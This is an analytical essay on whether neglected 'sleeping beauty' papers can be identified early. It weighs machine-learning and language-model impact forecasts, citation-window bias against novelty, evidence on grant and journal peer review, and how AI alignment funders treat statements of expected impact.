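To rescue neglected papers, a funder would have to find them before they are widely cited. In 2017 Dey and colleagues tried to do this without a theory of how citations grow. They trained a model on examples of sleeping beauties and other papers to learn which features separated the two groups. As far as they knew, they were the first to try this.

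### The first machine-learning test

Dey and colleagues took 2,300 of their computer science sleeping beauties, all published between 1960 and 1980, and 2,300 randomly chosen other papers from the same years. For each paper they recorded 14 features, which describe the paper itself (such as its number of keywords and references), its authors, the journal or conference it appeared in, the papers it cites and the papers that had cited it so far. They tried three methods, and the most successful was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of points.

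They ran the test as of six dates between 1980 and 1995, recalculating the features for each date. For 1980, the machine flagged 1,426 papers, of which 1,046 were sleeping beauties, a precision of 0.73. There were 2,300 sleeping beauties to find, so the recall was 0.45. The F-score for sleeping beauties, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. The article's conclusion gives a higher F-score of 0.70, but in the 1980 results that is the score for recognising ordinary papers.

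Dey and colleagues describe the precision of 0.73 as the result "immediately after" publication, which would be impressive, but only the youngest papers in their sample were new at the first test date, in 1980. A paper from 1960 was already 20 years old by then. They define a sleep as lasting at least ten years, so every paper from before 1970 had already passed the minimum, and some were probably waking.

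The training also used hindsight. Dey and colleagues split the papers into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this for each part. This standard procedure meant that the model was trained on papers from the same years as the ones it was tested on. The labels were based on citations up to 2011, so nobody in 1980 could have known which of those papers would wake.

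A more serious problem is that the study used only papers that eventually had at least 20 citations. If you know that a paper will get 20 citations and it has hardly any yet, you can be fairly sure they will come late. Among papers in general, one with hardly any citations will most likely never get many. The machine never had to distinguish sleeping beauties from papers that remain little cited, which is the distinction a funder would care about.

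The most informative feature was how evenly a paper's citations were spread over the subfields of computer science. Dey and colleagues took this as a sign that papers with interdisciplinary appeal are more likely to become popular later. They may be right, but their feature ranking shows only that the two groups differ in spread, not which group's is wider. A paper with no citations has no spread, and a paper with one usually has very little, so the feature may have worked partly by picking out papers with few citations by the test date.

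The next most informative features were the number of papers in the publication venue and whether that venue was a journal or a conference. The number of references, the number of keywords and the popularity of the cited papers provided almost no information.

### What happens at realistic base rates

Half the papers in the test were sleeping beauties, a far higher share than in any real collection. How much this difference affects precision depends on the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary papers flagged by mistake. The machine flagged 380 of the 2,300 ordinary papers, or about 17%.

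If the machine made errors at the same rates on all 178,383 papers in Dey and colleagues' pool, it would find about 2,300 of the 5,086 sleeping beauties (2.85% of the pool). It would also flag about 28,600 of the 173,297 other papers, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. In the full collection of about two million papers, it would make the same 2,300 correct flags and about 330,000 false ones, and its precision would fall below 1%.

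This calculation is easier with odds. In the balanced test, a randomly chosen paper had even odds of being a sleeping beauty, while a flagged paper had odds of 73 to 27. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at any base rate, as long as the error rates stay the same. The last row of the table applies the same multiplier to medical papers that had at most one citation a year for five years.

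| Pool | Share that are sleeping beauties | Share of flagged papers that are | Flagged papers per correct flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced test | 50% | 73% | 1.4 |
| Computer science, at least 20 citations | 2.85% | 7% | 13 |
| All computer science | 0.25% | 0.7% | 150 |
| Quiet medical papers | 0.12% | 0.3% | 300 |

The two computer science base rates may be too low for the years in the test. At least 2,300 of the 5,086 sleeping beauties date from 1960 to 1980, when the field was small, and the newest papers in the pool could not qualify. If a fifth of the well-cited papers from those years were sleeping beauties, about 40% of the flags would be correct. But the error rates would probably be higher outside the test, because papers that never wake look much like papers that will.

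A multiplier of 2.7 is better than guessing, but for the quiet medical papers, a method would have to multiply the odds by about 90 to produce a list on which one paper in ten eventually woke. Requiring a paper to have five separate flags, each as good as Dey and colleagues' and independent of the others, would be enough, but recall would then be about 2% (0.45⁵). Real signals also overlap, so a fifth flag would add less than the first.

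### Early citations, patents and novelty

Early citation counts are easy to obtain and can narrow the search, because papers with no early citations are the least likely to wake. In van Raan's physics counts, someone looking for future sleeping beauties could skip these papers and miss only about 1% of the cases. That would still leave 1.4 million papers with few early citations, nearly all of which did not wake.

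The timing of the early citations may help too. Li, Shi and colleagues concluded in 2014 that papers cited late in their sleep are more likely to wake than papers cited early in it. This fits van Raan and Winnink's finding that citations to medical sleeping beauties rose slowly, on average, before the papers woke.

An average can make the rise look more gradual than it is for any single paper, because different papers jump in different years. To explain their method, van Raan and Winnink invented a sleeping beauty with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 citations in its first five years, then 1, 5, 9, 10 and 15 in the next five. At the end of year five, the only unusual sign is one citation, which a great many papers that never become widely cited also have by then. Van Raan and Winnink did not plot a separate curve for papers that stayed rarely cited, so it isn't clear how many of those also show a slight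 rise.

A funder who relied on patent citations to find sleeping beauties early would miss nearly all of them. Within five years of publication, patents had cited only 6.0% of the medical sleeping beauties that slept for five years, 4.2% of those that slept for ten, 2 of the 110 that slept for 20 and none of the 62 that slept for 25.

A patent citation could still be a precise signal if patents almost never cited papers that stay quiet. Van Raan and Winnink don't report how often patents cite such papers. If patents had cited just 1% of the 4.3 million quiet medical papers that did not wake within five years of publication, they would have flagged about 43,000 papers wrongly and 313 correctly, and the precision would again be below 1%. For one flagged paper in ten to be a sleeping beauty, patents could have cited no more than about one in 1,500 of those 4.3 million.

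Novelty is the signal that best fits the idea of a paper ahead of its time. Tao and colleagues found that novel physics papers were more likely than conventional ones to become sleeping beauties. They also found that moderately novel work was more likely to have high impact than either highly radical or conventional work. So choosing the most novel papers would not mean choosing the most promising ones.

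*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) reports a similar difficulty. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so a paper with high perplexity departs from what scientists usually write. The study used five open models to score more than two million papers published just after the models were trained. Papers with the highest perplexity were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. Perplexity therefore seems to identify risky papers, which could be useful to a funder who wants to take risks, but it doesn't separate the good ones from the bad ones. The papers are also too recent for anyone to know which of the discounted ones are sleeping beauties.

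### Recognising a paper that has begun to wake

Recognising an awakening is much easier than predicting one. Dey and colleagues' recall rose only from 0.45 to 0.48 between 1980 and 1987, then to 0.54 in 1990 and 0.65 in 1995, when precision reached 0.80. By 1995 even the youngest papers in the sample were 15 years old, and many of the sleeping beauties must already have been collecting citations. The false-positive rate stayed at about 17% throughout. Even with the later data, a flag multiplied the odds that a paper was a sleeping beauty by only about 3.9, which would give a precision of about 10% at a base rate of 2.85%.

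Some later methods depend entirely on citation histories. Li, Ma and Feng (2024) trained machine-learning models on the citation trends of past sleeping beauties to find potential ones in chemistry, then used an index of breakthrough research to choose among the candidates. The method might pick up a paper that is starting to wake, but it can't be used on the day a paper comes out because the paper has no citation trend yet.

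Hu and colleagues compared the shape of a paper's citation history with that of a known sleeping beauty. Their study has a similar limit, because they applied this method only to papers already in the most cited 1%. The results can't show whether anyone could have picked those papers out while they were obscure.

The measure is also less reliable for papers with short citation histories. The average distance between the AI papers and Einstein's 1905 paper fell from 1.35 for papers from 1991 to 0.64 for papers from 2010. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the citation record may affect the measure. If it does, newer papers look more like sleeping beauties just because they have fewer years to compare, which is a serious flaw in a method meant to identify such papers early.

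Hu and colleagues had first tried the method on ten sleeping beauties by Nobel laureates, measuring how far nine of them were from the tenth. For comparison, they measured how far each of the ten was from five highly cited AI papers whose recognition had not been delayed. The sleeping beauties were generally closer to each other than to the AI papers. But for a 1963 physics paper by Richard Feynman and Frank Vernon, the two distances were 0.52 and 0.54, so the groups were not clearly separated even with decades of citation data.

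A funder who notices an awakening in its first year or two could still help, for example by telling researchers in other fields about the paper. But by then other people have already found it, and the neglect has ended.

Sheng, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable XGBoost‑SHAP machine learning model for identifying scientific breakthroughs*, trained a model on papers that won Nobel and Lasker prizes. The field came to agree that these papers were important, whether early or late, so a model that identifies them isn't necessarily good at finding neglected ones.

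### Language models as forecasters of impact

Dey and colleagues' model used the number of keywords in a paper but not the paper's content. Language models can use the text, and several 2026 studies tested how well they predict which papers will succeed.

Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network to predict citations from those numbers and the publication date. Their data came from nearly three million papers on the preprint server arXiv, and they counted only citations from other arXiv papers. For the main test, they trained the network on older papers, using only citation counts available by April 2021, and then used it to rank papers from the first months of that year. This avoids the hindsight in Dey and colleagues' training.

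In *SCIIMPACT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of two papers and asked which had more impact. The benchmark has 215,928 pairs covering 19 fields and seven kinds of impact, including citations, prizes, patents and media attention. In a citation pair, both papers come from the same field and year, both have at least ten citations, and one has at least twice as many as the other.

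Vital, Silva and Amancio (2026), in *From Node2Vec to GPT-based GraphRAG*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the probability that a paper would be in the most cited fifth of its journal at the end of each year up to the tenth. Most of their work used a materials science journal. The model did better with only the paper's own title, abstract and basic details than when it was also shown related papers and their citation records, which they had expected might help.

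The table gives each study's best result on citations. A rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen top paper above a randomly chosen other paper, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Study | Best result | Papers tested | Years of citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Jacobson | Rank correlation 0.62 | 2021 | 5 |
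| Zhu and colleagues | 70% of pairs correct | 2001–2020 | About 5 to 24 |
| Vital and colleagues | AUC 0.87 | 2009–2020 | Up to 10 |

These are good scores for predictions based on little more than an abstract. In a separate test on papers from early 2024, the top 5% of papers in Li and Jacobson's ranking collected 37% of all the citations over the next two years. Ordinary success seems to be much more predictable than delayed recognition, but a method that predicts one well can be useless for predicting the other.

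### Whether these forecasts could detect a late bloomer

Li and Jacobson trained their network on five years of citations. Romans's supergravity paper, which had none for ten years, would have counted as a failure in both the training and the test. Training on it would have lowered the network's scores for similar papers. If sleeping beauties have anything in common in how they are written, the network would learn to rank them low.

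Li and Jacobson found that predictions improved steadily as the horizon lengthened from one year to five, which they attribute to noise in early citation counts. But with a 15-year horizon, a network trained in 2026 could learn only from papers published by 2011. Their network was already less accurate for papers from 2020 to 2023 than for earlier ones, apparently because the mix of fields on arXiv had changed, and older training data would make this worse.

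Li and Jacobson also trained a version to predict PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from well-cited papers. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.47. They explain that PageRank depends on how later papers will cite each other, which is much harder to infer from an abstract. Whether a sleeping beauty gets recognized seems to depend even more on later work.

Some evidence suggests that the network does not favour novelty either. Li and Jacobson used it to choose among research ideas written by one language model, then had a second language model rate the ideas. On a ten-point scale, the chosen ideas scored 0.82 points higher for significance than ideas produced without selection, but only 0.01 points higher for novelty.

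Vital and colleagues' ten-year horizon is longer but doesn't solve the problem. They counted all the citations a paper had collected up to each year, so a paper that went almost uncited for ten years would be outside the top fifth in every year. A model that gave such a paper a high probability would score worse for it, even if the paper was widely cited later.

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark does allow enough time for delayed recognition. They counted citations up to the middle of 2025, so a paper from 2001 could sleep for a decade and still become the more cited of its pair. Accuracy was about the same for papers from 2001 to 2005 as for papers from 2016 to 2020. But they did not report separate results for papers whose citations came late, and these are probably so rare among the pairs that a model could get all of them wrong without noticeably lowering its score. The minimum of ten citations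 also removes most of the papers that never wake, much as Dey and colleagues' minimum of 20 did.

### Whether the models already knew the outcome

A model that learned from text written in 2025 may have read that a paper from 2005 became famous, in which case it can pick that paper from memory. Zhu and colleagues say their benchmark is "not purely" a test of forecasting for this reason. The models did best on prizes, especially Nobel Prizes, and Nobel-winning papers are also the ones people write about most. In the Nobel questions, the models had to tell a scientist's prize-winning paper from another by the same person. Models without special training got 74% of these right, and those that Zhu and colleagues trained on the benchmark got 90%.

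Zhu and colleagues argue that memory can't be the main factor because extra training on the benchmark improved the results so much. This is reasonable, but the extra training might also have taught the models to make better use of what they remembered.

The same doubt applies to GPT-5.5, which Vital and colleagues tested on papers published several years before its training. Its AUC rose from 0.69 for the publication year to 0.87 for year ten. They suggest that signs of future impact become easier to identify as evidence accumulates after publication, but the model made all its predictions for a paper at once, from the same abstract, so it saw none of that evidence. The longer-run labels may be less noisy, as Li and Jacobson found. One would also expect the AUC to rise if the model partly remembered which papers had become well known. They instructed the model to use only the information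 in the prompt, but that can't remove what it had learned. Vital and colleagues call for tests on papers published after a model's training.

Li and Jacobson ran such a test, asking GPT-4o and Hermes 3, whose knowledge ended in late 2023, to predict two-year citations for 62,555 papers from early 2024. The rank correlations were 0.34 and 0.31, compared with 0.58 for their own network. Some hindsight may have reached the network because a recent language model encoded the abstracts, but this seems a much weaker source of hindsight than asking such a model for predictions directly. GPT-4o and Hermes 3 are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

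Testing whether a model can predict sleeping beauties is very slow. The model must have been trained before the papers were recognized, and the papers need time to be overlooked and then recognized. If the best model of 2026 picked future sleeping beauties from that year's papers, a paper that was overlooked for ten years would not begin to provide evidence that the model was right until 2036.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a language model can identify sleeping beauties in advance. *FAME* (2026), another method for forecasting impact, lists them among the things future versions must model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts, but it tested judgement about experiments whose results arrive soon.

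Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on text from before a certain date, which Zhu and colleagues suggest as a way to isolate real forecasting ability. For example, a model trained only on text up to 2005 could rank papers from that year that had few citations by 2010, and researchers could check the ranking against citations since 2010. The sample would have to include papers that never became widely cited, in their true proportion. An accurate ranking would be the first real evidence that anyone can identify overlooked papers early. The model would have far less text to learn from than current models do, though, so a poor ranking would not show that a stronger model would fail.

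## How citation metrics and peer review treat work that takes long to be recognised

A short citation window misses sleeping beauties, but they are so rare that an evaluator might reasonably accept the loss. Undervaluing a common kind of good paper would be harder to accept. Many researchers suspect that short windows undervalue novel work, because readers need time to understand it and find uses for it.

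### Novel papers in short citation windows

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tested this suspicion on 1,056,936 research articles from 2001, covering all fields in Web of Science. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Only 11% of the papers did. A paper's novelty score rises with the number of new pairs, and a pair counts for more if the two journals usually appear alongside different journals in reference lists. Wang and colleagues called papers highly novel if they scored in the top 1% of their field, and called the other papers with a new pair moderately novel.

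They then counted citations over 14 years. The odds of reaching the most cited 1% of a field and year were 40% higher for highly novel papers than for comparable papers with no new pairs. The absolute advantage is small. If a conventional paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about 1.4%. Citations to highly novel papers also varied 15% more, which fits the idea that novel work is riskier.

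Short citation windows hid the advantage of novel papers. Over the first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the top 1% most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers had no clear advantage until the window reached nine years.

Wang and colleagues count the publication year as the first year, so the four-year window used by Field-Weighted Citation Impact is just long enough to include the point at which highly novel papers overtake conventional ones. A window of two or three years is too short. For moderately novel papers, which are about ten times as numerous, even four years is much too short. But they don't necessarily rank below conventional papers when the window ends before their later advantage appears.

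Two other results suggest that novel papers struggle for recognition in their own fields. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers, so an evaluator who judges papers by their journals would rate them lower from the day of publication. Novel papers were also more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own.

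*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* puts the reversal later, at about eight years. It uses pairs of research topics instead of pairs of journals, in 34 million papers from 1900 to 2020. Sometimes a paper that connects two topics for the first time closes a ring of linked topics that has no links yet across its middle. In the study's terms, the empty middle is a knowledge gap, and 0.84% of papers open one. Leonard Adleman did this in 1994 when he used DNA molecules to solve a mathematical problem about routes through a network.

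| Type of paper | Citations after 5 years | Citations after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens a gap | 6.1% fewer | 31.4% more |
| New pair of topics, no gap | 1.9% fewer | 6.0% more |

Each comparison is with papers that make no new pair. The later gain for gap-opening papers is large, but the early loss is small. A paper that would otherwise have had 33 citations after five years would have 31, and no panel would treat the two differently. An average can hide a few papers that took much longer to be recognised. The 1991 paper on optical coherence tomography, a way of imaging the retina, has a higher beauty coefficient than 97% of papers in its field, and the technique took more than a decade to become standard in eye medicine. Adleman's paper, by contrast, had 253 citations within five years.

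In physics, Tao and colleagues found that 59.15% of highly delayed papers were novel, compared with 38.44% of papers that physicists recognised at once. The chance that a novel paper will be highly delayed is probably far lower than 59%. If 1% of physics papers were highly delayed and physicists recognised all the others at once, the chance would be about 1.5% for a novel paper and 0.7% for a conventional one. The definition of novelty must be broad, since it includes more than a third of the promptly recognised papers.

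All these indicators measure new combinations of existing journals or topics. In *Triadic Novelty*, Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) also looked for papers that introduced a topic new to their field, using 41,623 articles on philanthropy and non-profit organisations. Articles that joined distant topics tended to gain citations within five years, but those that introduced new topics were often overlooked. The study covers only one field, and five-year counts can't show whether the overlooked articles did well later. Still, the results suggest that early recognition depends on the type of novelty, and that an indicator based on combinations could miss some of the papers that wait longest to be recognised.

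### Why prompt recognition can still be the rule

The findings on novelty are compatible with Glänzel and Garfield's claim that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. A paper might be in the top 3% of its field by citations after three years and the top 1% after ten. Wang and colleagues would count it as a top paper that a short citation window missed, while Glänzel and Garfield would correctly say that scientists noticed it promptly.

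The two studies also measured different things. Glänzel and Garfield counted papers that went from almost no citations to a great many. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of success for classes of papers, and those odds can differ even if hardly any papers in either class are sleeping beauties.

The harm a short citation window does depends on how evaluators use it. An evaluator who uses a five-year count only to set aside papers with almost no citations will miss few papers that later become highly cited. But hiring only researchers whose papers are in the top 1% after three years will tend to favour conventional work over novel work that would have overtaken it.

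### Whether reviewers mark down novel proposals

Peer reviewers can read the work, or a plan for it, so they could in principle see its value long before citations accumulate. They could also reject an idea because it is unfamiliar.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition for ideas on endocrine-related disease at a US medical school. The competition drew 150 proposals of about six pages each. The team recruited 142 researchers from the school as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. They rated each proposal's impact on "disease care, patients, or research" from 1 to 10.

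To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject terms, and the team calculated what fraction of its pairs of terms had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. In a simple straight-line estimate, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, a large gap when the average score is 5.7. But a straight line fits poorly, because nearly all the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty went with higher scores.

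Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. Those nearest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those farthest away, which Boudreau and colleagues think is because specialists notice more flaws. They found no sign that the penalty for novelty depended on how close the evaluator was, so replacing specialists with outsiders might raise scores without helping novel proposals in particular.

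The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise because the team could assign evaluators at random but couldn't assign novelty. The novelty evidence rests on the 689 scores for which they had details about the applicants. They also didn't observe the quality of the proposals, and they say they can't rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average. If so, the low scores were fair. Wang and colleagues' results don't settle this, because their data include only completed and published research, so a novel project that failed without producing a paper would be missing.

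Reviewers may dislike risk more than novelty. In an experiment reported in *Peer review* (2022), reviewers scored proposals from mock comments by a lead reviewer. The risks described in the comments predicted scores more strongly than the strengths did. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) looked for a penalty in real decisions by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. For 103,164 funding periods of its standard research grant between 1980 and 2015, they measured risk in four ways and checked whether the grant was renewed.

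| Measure of risk | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth compared with safest tenth |
| --- | --- |
| Disruption: the work displaced earlier research instead of building on it | 11.1 points lower |
| Extreme outcomes: results ranged from great success to failure | 9.5 points lower |
| Pivoting: the scientist moved away from earlier work | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out: the topic differed from what others in the field studied | 4.0 points lower |

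The NIH renewed about 45% of the grants overall, so the largest of these gaps is roughly a quarter of the overall renewal rate. Azoulay and Greenblatt found a larger penalty for new investigators, who have less of a track record to reassure a panel.

Azoulay and Greenblatt stress that these are associations. They inferred risk from the papers a grant had already produced, so panels may have reacted to visible failures rather than to risk itself. The penalty remained after they controlled for the number and quality of papers, though it sometimes shrank. They also couldn't tell scientists who were denied renewal from those who never applied. Among the renewed grants, however, the riskier ones generally drew more citations from patents, as one would expect if panels had held risky work to a higher standard.

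Novel grants, unlike risky ones, had higher renewal rates. The apparent conflict with Boudreau and colleagues may arise because the two studies define novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs of terms that no paper had ever combined. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared within the previous three years, some of which must have been fashionable by then. A panel could easily reward a topic that other scientists had recently taken up and still mark down one that nobody had tried.

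### Why journals may treat novelty differently

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found that journals favoured novel manuscripts. It analysed about 27,000 submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals, and measured each manuscript's novelty by how unusual its most unusual pairs of cited journals were. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Editors seem to have caused most of this difference. Outside reviewers' recommendations were only weakly related to novelty, but at *Cell*, editors accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic.

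Teplitskiy and colleagues also measured how conventional most of a manuscript's references were. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth. Manuscripts that placed something unusual in a familiar setting generally did best. Those with no familiar setting, which are closer to what Stent meant by premature, were less likely to be accepted.

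Teplitskiy and colleagues measured novelty from published papers, and their data lack about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions, mostly because nobody could match them to a published version. If highly novel manuscripts were especially likely to be missing, the study would overstate how much *Cell* favoured novelty. The result is also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding of novel papers in lower-impact journals. Researchers may submit such papers to less prominent journals, or the difference may come from how the two studies measured novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues did find that journals were less likely to accept manuscripts that cited many different journals, which could disadvantage some of the papers that Wang and colleagues call novel.

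The difference between grants and journals may also be real. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which reviewers are unbiased and like surprising ideas. An idea can only surprise people who start out doubting it. On this account, reviewers would reject a novel proposal because the applicant has little evidence yet to overcome their doubt, but the same reviewers would accept the paper that came out of it once they could see the results.

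Novel ideas might also fail because reviewers disagree about them. *Choose Your Moments* points out that funding agencies usually average reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. A proposal with scores of 10, 10, 4 and 4 averages 7 and loses to one with four scores of 8, even though half its reviewers thought it was outstanding. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that journal reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional manuscripts as over novel ones. Grant reviewers could still disagree more over novel proposals, because they have less information to judge from.

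### Whether grant scores predict citations

A reviewer who is biased against novelty can still be a useful judge of most work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises the largest test of grant reviewers' foresight, which covers more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with a score one standard deviation worse than the average led to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The scores predicted high-impact papers, which critics most often accuse reviewers of missing, slightly better than they predicted citations in general.

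Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The NIH ranks applications by percentile, with 0 the best, and now seldom funds any beyond the 20th, so they looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. When they compared a grant from the more cited half with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score 54% of the time. Scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in grants' output. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334 (17%) produced no citations.

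Fang and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones but can't rank the good ones. They suggest that the NIH could choose at random among applications in the top 20%. But their own figures allow a reading more favourable to peer review. A score ten percentile points better went with about 96 more citations on average (9.6 per point), which is a lot when half the grants had fewer than 128. Citations vary so widely between grants that a score can be almost useless for predicting how one grant will do and still help an agency that funds thousands. Some of the 96 may reflect a rise in citations over the decades, although the original analysis found that the year of funding did not explain the relationship.

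Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs its peer review, objected to testing reviewers by comparing their scores with the results of grants (*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, 2015). Researchers can make this comparison only for funded grants, which cover a narrow range of scores. The few grants funded despite worse scores are not typical of applications with such scores, because the agency picks them for particular reasons. The NIH also negotiates with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found. All three facts would tend to make reviewers look worse at predicting results than they are.

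None of this shows how reviewers treat work that is recognised late. The NIH analyses counted citations up to 2013, so a grant from 1985 had more than 20 years to accumulate them and one from 2008 had about five. The totals include late citations, but neither analysis separated grants whose papers were recognised late from those whose papers were recognised immediately. Sleeping beauties are so rare that the results would look almost the same if reviewers were good at spotting early successes but very bad at spotting sleeping beauties.

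### What journals turn away

Researchers can study reviewers' mistakes by following rejected manuscripts, since many are later published in another journal and collect citations there. In the best-known study of this kind, Siler, Lee and Bero followed manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004 (Bloom, *Peer review and gatekeeping*, *BMJ* blog, 2014). The three journals accepted 62 of the 1,008 manuscripts, and 757 of the 946 they rejected were published elsewhere (*Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance*, Physics Today, 2014).

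The journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers. But they had accepted only 62 of the 819 published papers, or 7.6%. If the editors had drawn those 62 at random, the top 14 would have included about one of them on average, and none about a third of the time. So the result doesn't show that the journals were biased against the best papers. It also gives no sign that they could recognise the very best, although the papers they accepted were cited more on average.

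It is also weak evidence about peer reviewers, because editors had rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them out for review. About three-quarters of all the rejected manuscripts were also turned down this way. The blog post *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* also objects that Siler and his co-authors suggested reviewers might resist radical work but had no data on whether the rejected papers were radical. A large clinical trial can be cited many times without containing an unusual idea.

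Ecology journals made fewer obvious mistakes. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) surveyed authors about the history of 10,580 published papers. Only 3.8% of rejected papers went on to gain more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. Editors were also much less likely to reject a paper that later ranked in the top tenth by citations in the journal that published it.

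The 3.8% probably understates the errors. Most of the rejected papers moved to less prominent journals, where equally good papers tend to get fewer citations. More importantly for delayed recognition, none of the papers had more than nine years to gather citations, because they came out between 2009 and 2015 and the study appeared in 2018. Any that later become sleeping beauties would therefore count as correct rejections.

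Rejection by a journal also does less harm than rejection by a funder. About 80% of the manuscripts that the three medical journals rejected were published anyway, where readers could find them later. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects they fail to get a grant for. An abandoned project leaves no paper to rediscover, so it can't show up in any count of sleeping beauties.

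### Requiring a statement of expected impact

For about a decade, until 2020, the UK research councils asked grant applicants for a "pathways to impact" statement that explained who might benefit from the research and how. This is the clearest large-scale example of requiring a theory of impact in advance, but none of the studies above compares applicants who had to write such a statement with applicants who did not. The studies therefore can't show whether the requirement changed which projects won funding, or whether it shut out work that would have been recognised late.

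The experiment by Boudreau and colleagues comes closest to testing how a written theory of impact would affect novel proposals. Its evaluators scored expected impact and gave low marks to the most novel proposals, but they judged impact themselves, without a written theory from the applicant. Such a theory might have helped a strange proposal by showing evaluators a use they would not have thought of, or might equally have hurt it, since a strange proposal has fewer precedents to cite and more steps to defend. NIH scores are even less relevant. NIH reviewers consider significance together with innovation, approach, the investigator and the institution, so the final score doesn't isolate their view of impact.

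An impact statement also doesn't have to be right to win a grant. In 1958, Hummers and Offeman could have made a good case for a quicker and safer way to produce graphite oxide without knowing that chemists would one day use it to make graphene. Romans would have had a harder time with his supergravity theory, at least if the funder wanted a practical benefit. The effect of requiring impact statements probably depends a good deal on whether funders count usefulness to other researchers as impact.

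Applicants may also drop unusual ideas to meet a requirement before any reviewer sees their work. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme set up to fund research quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would change their research programmes significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Some said they would pursue more ambitious work or test ideas that others thought unlikely to succeed. These answers are hypothetical and concern grant funding in general. But if an impact requirement has a similar effect, a study of submitted proposals would not detect this, because the unusual ideas would never have been submitted.

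A funder could test the requirement by asking a random half of its applicants for a statement, then comparing the submitted and winning proposals from each half. Within a year, it could learn whether the statements made the winning projects more conventional. To find out whether the statements excluded future sleeping beauties, it would also have to follow the rejected applicants and wait at least a decade after the papers appeared. It would need a very large number of grants, because at Glänzel and Garfield's rate of 1.3 per 10,000, a sample of 10,000 papers from each half would be expected to include only one or two sleeping beauties per half.

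## The argument applied to alignment funding

The main alignment funders ask about impact, but in their published guidance they mostly treat it as one consideration among several. The argument against impact scrutiny in alignment research, however, depends on the premise that funders insist on a theory of impact.

### What funders ask for

Coefficient Giving spends the most on AI safety, with $400 million in grants in 2025 and about $1 billion expected in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders. Longview Philanthropy, another large funder on the list, gave $60 million in 2025.

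Coefficient Giving issued its main recent call for technical research in early 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million, and applicants began with only a 300-word expression of interest. The funder said it might ask them to connect their proposals to its two motivations, which were to keep AI agents of roughly human ability under control and to find safety methods that would still work on far more capable systems. It could be relaxed about this because it had already chosen 21 research areas and explained why they might reduce risk, so applicants who proposed work in one of those areas could mostly rely on the funder's reasoning.

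Applicants with unfamiliar ideas had to meet extra requirements. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 areas, invited "moonshots", meaning entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people. Moonshot applicants needed a strong record in a difficult field and a strong case that the central problems were tractable. They also had to explain why their approach "would meaningfully reduce risk if it goes well". Theoretical research on how neural networks learn had to be potentially applicable to real systems such as language models.

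The same funder was more explicit about impact in its call for governance research. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness among the criteria.

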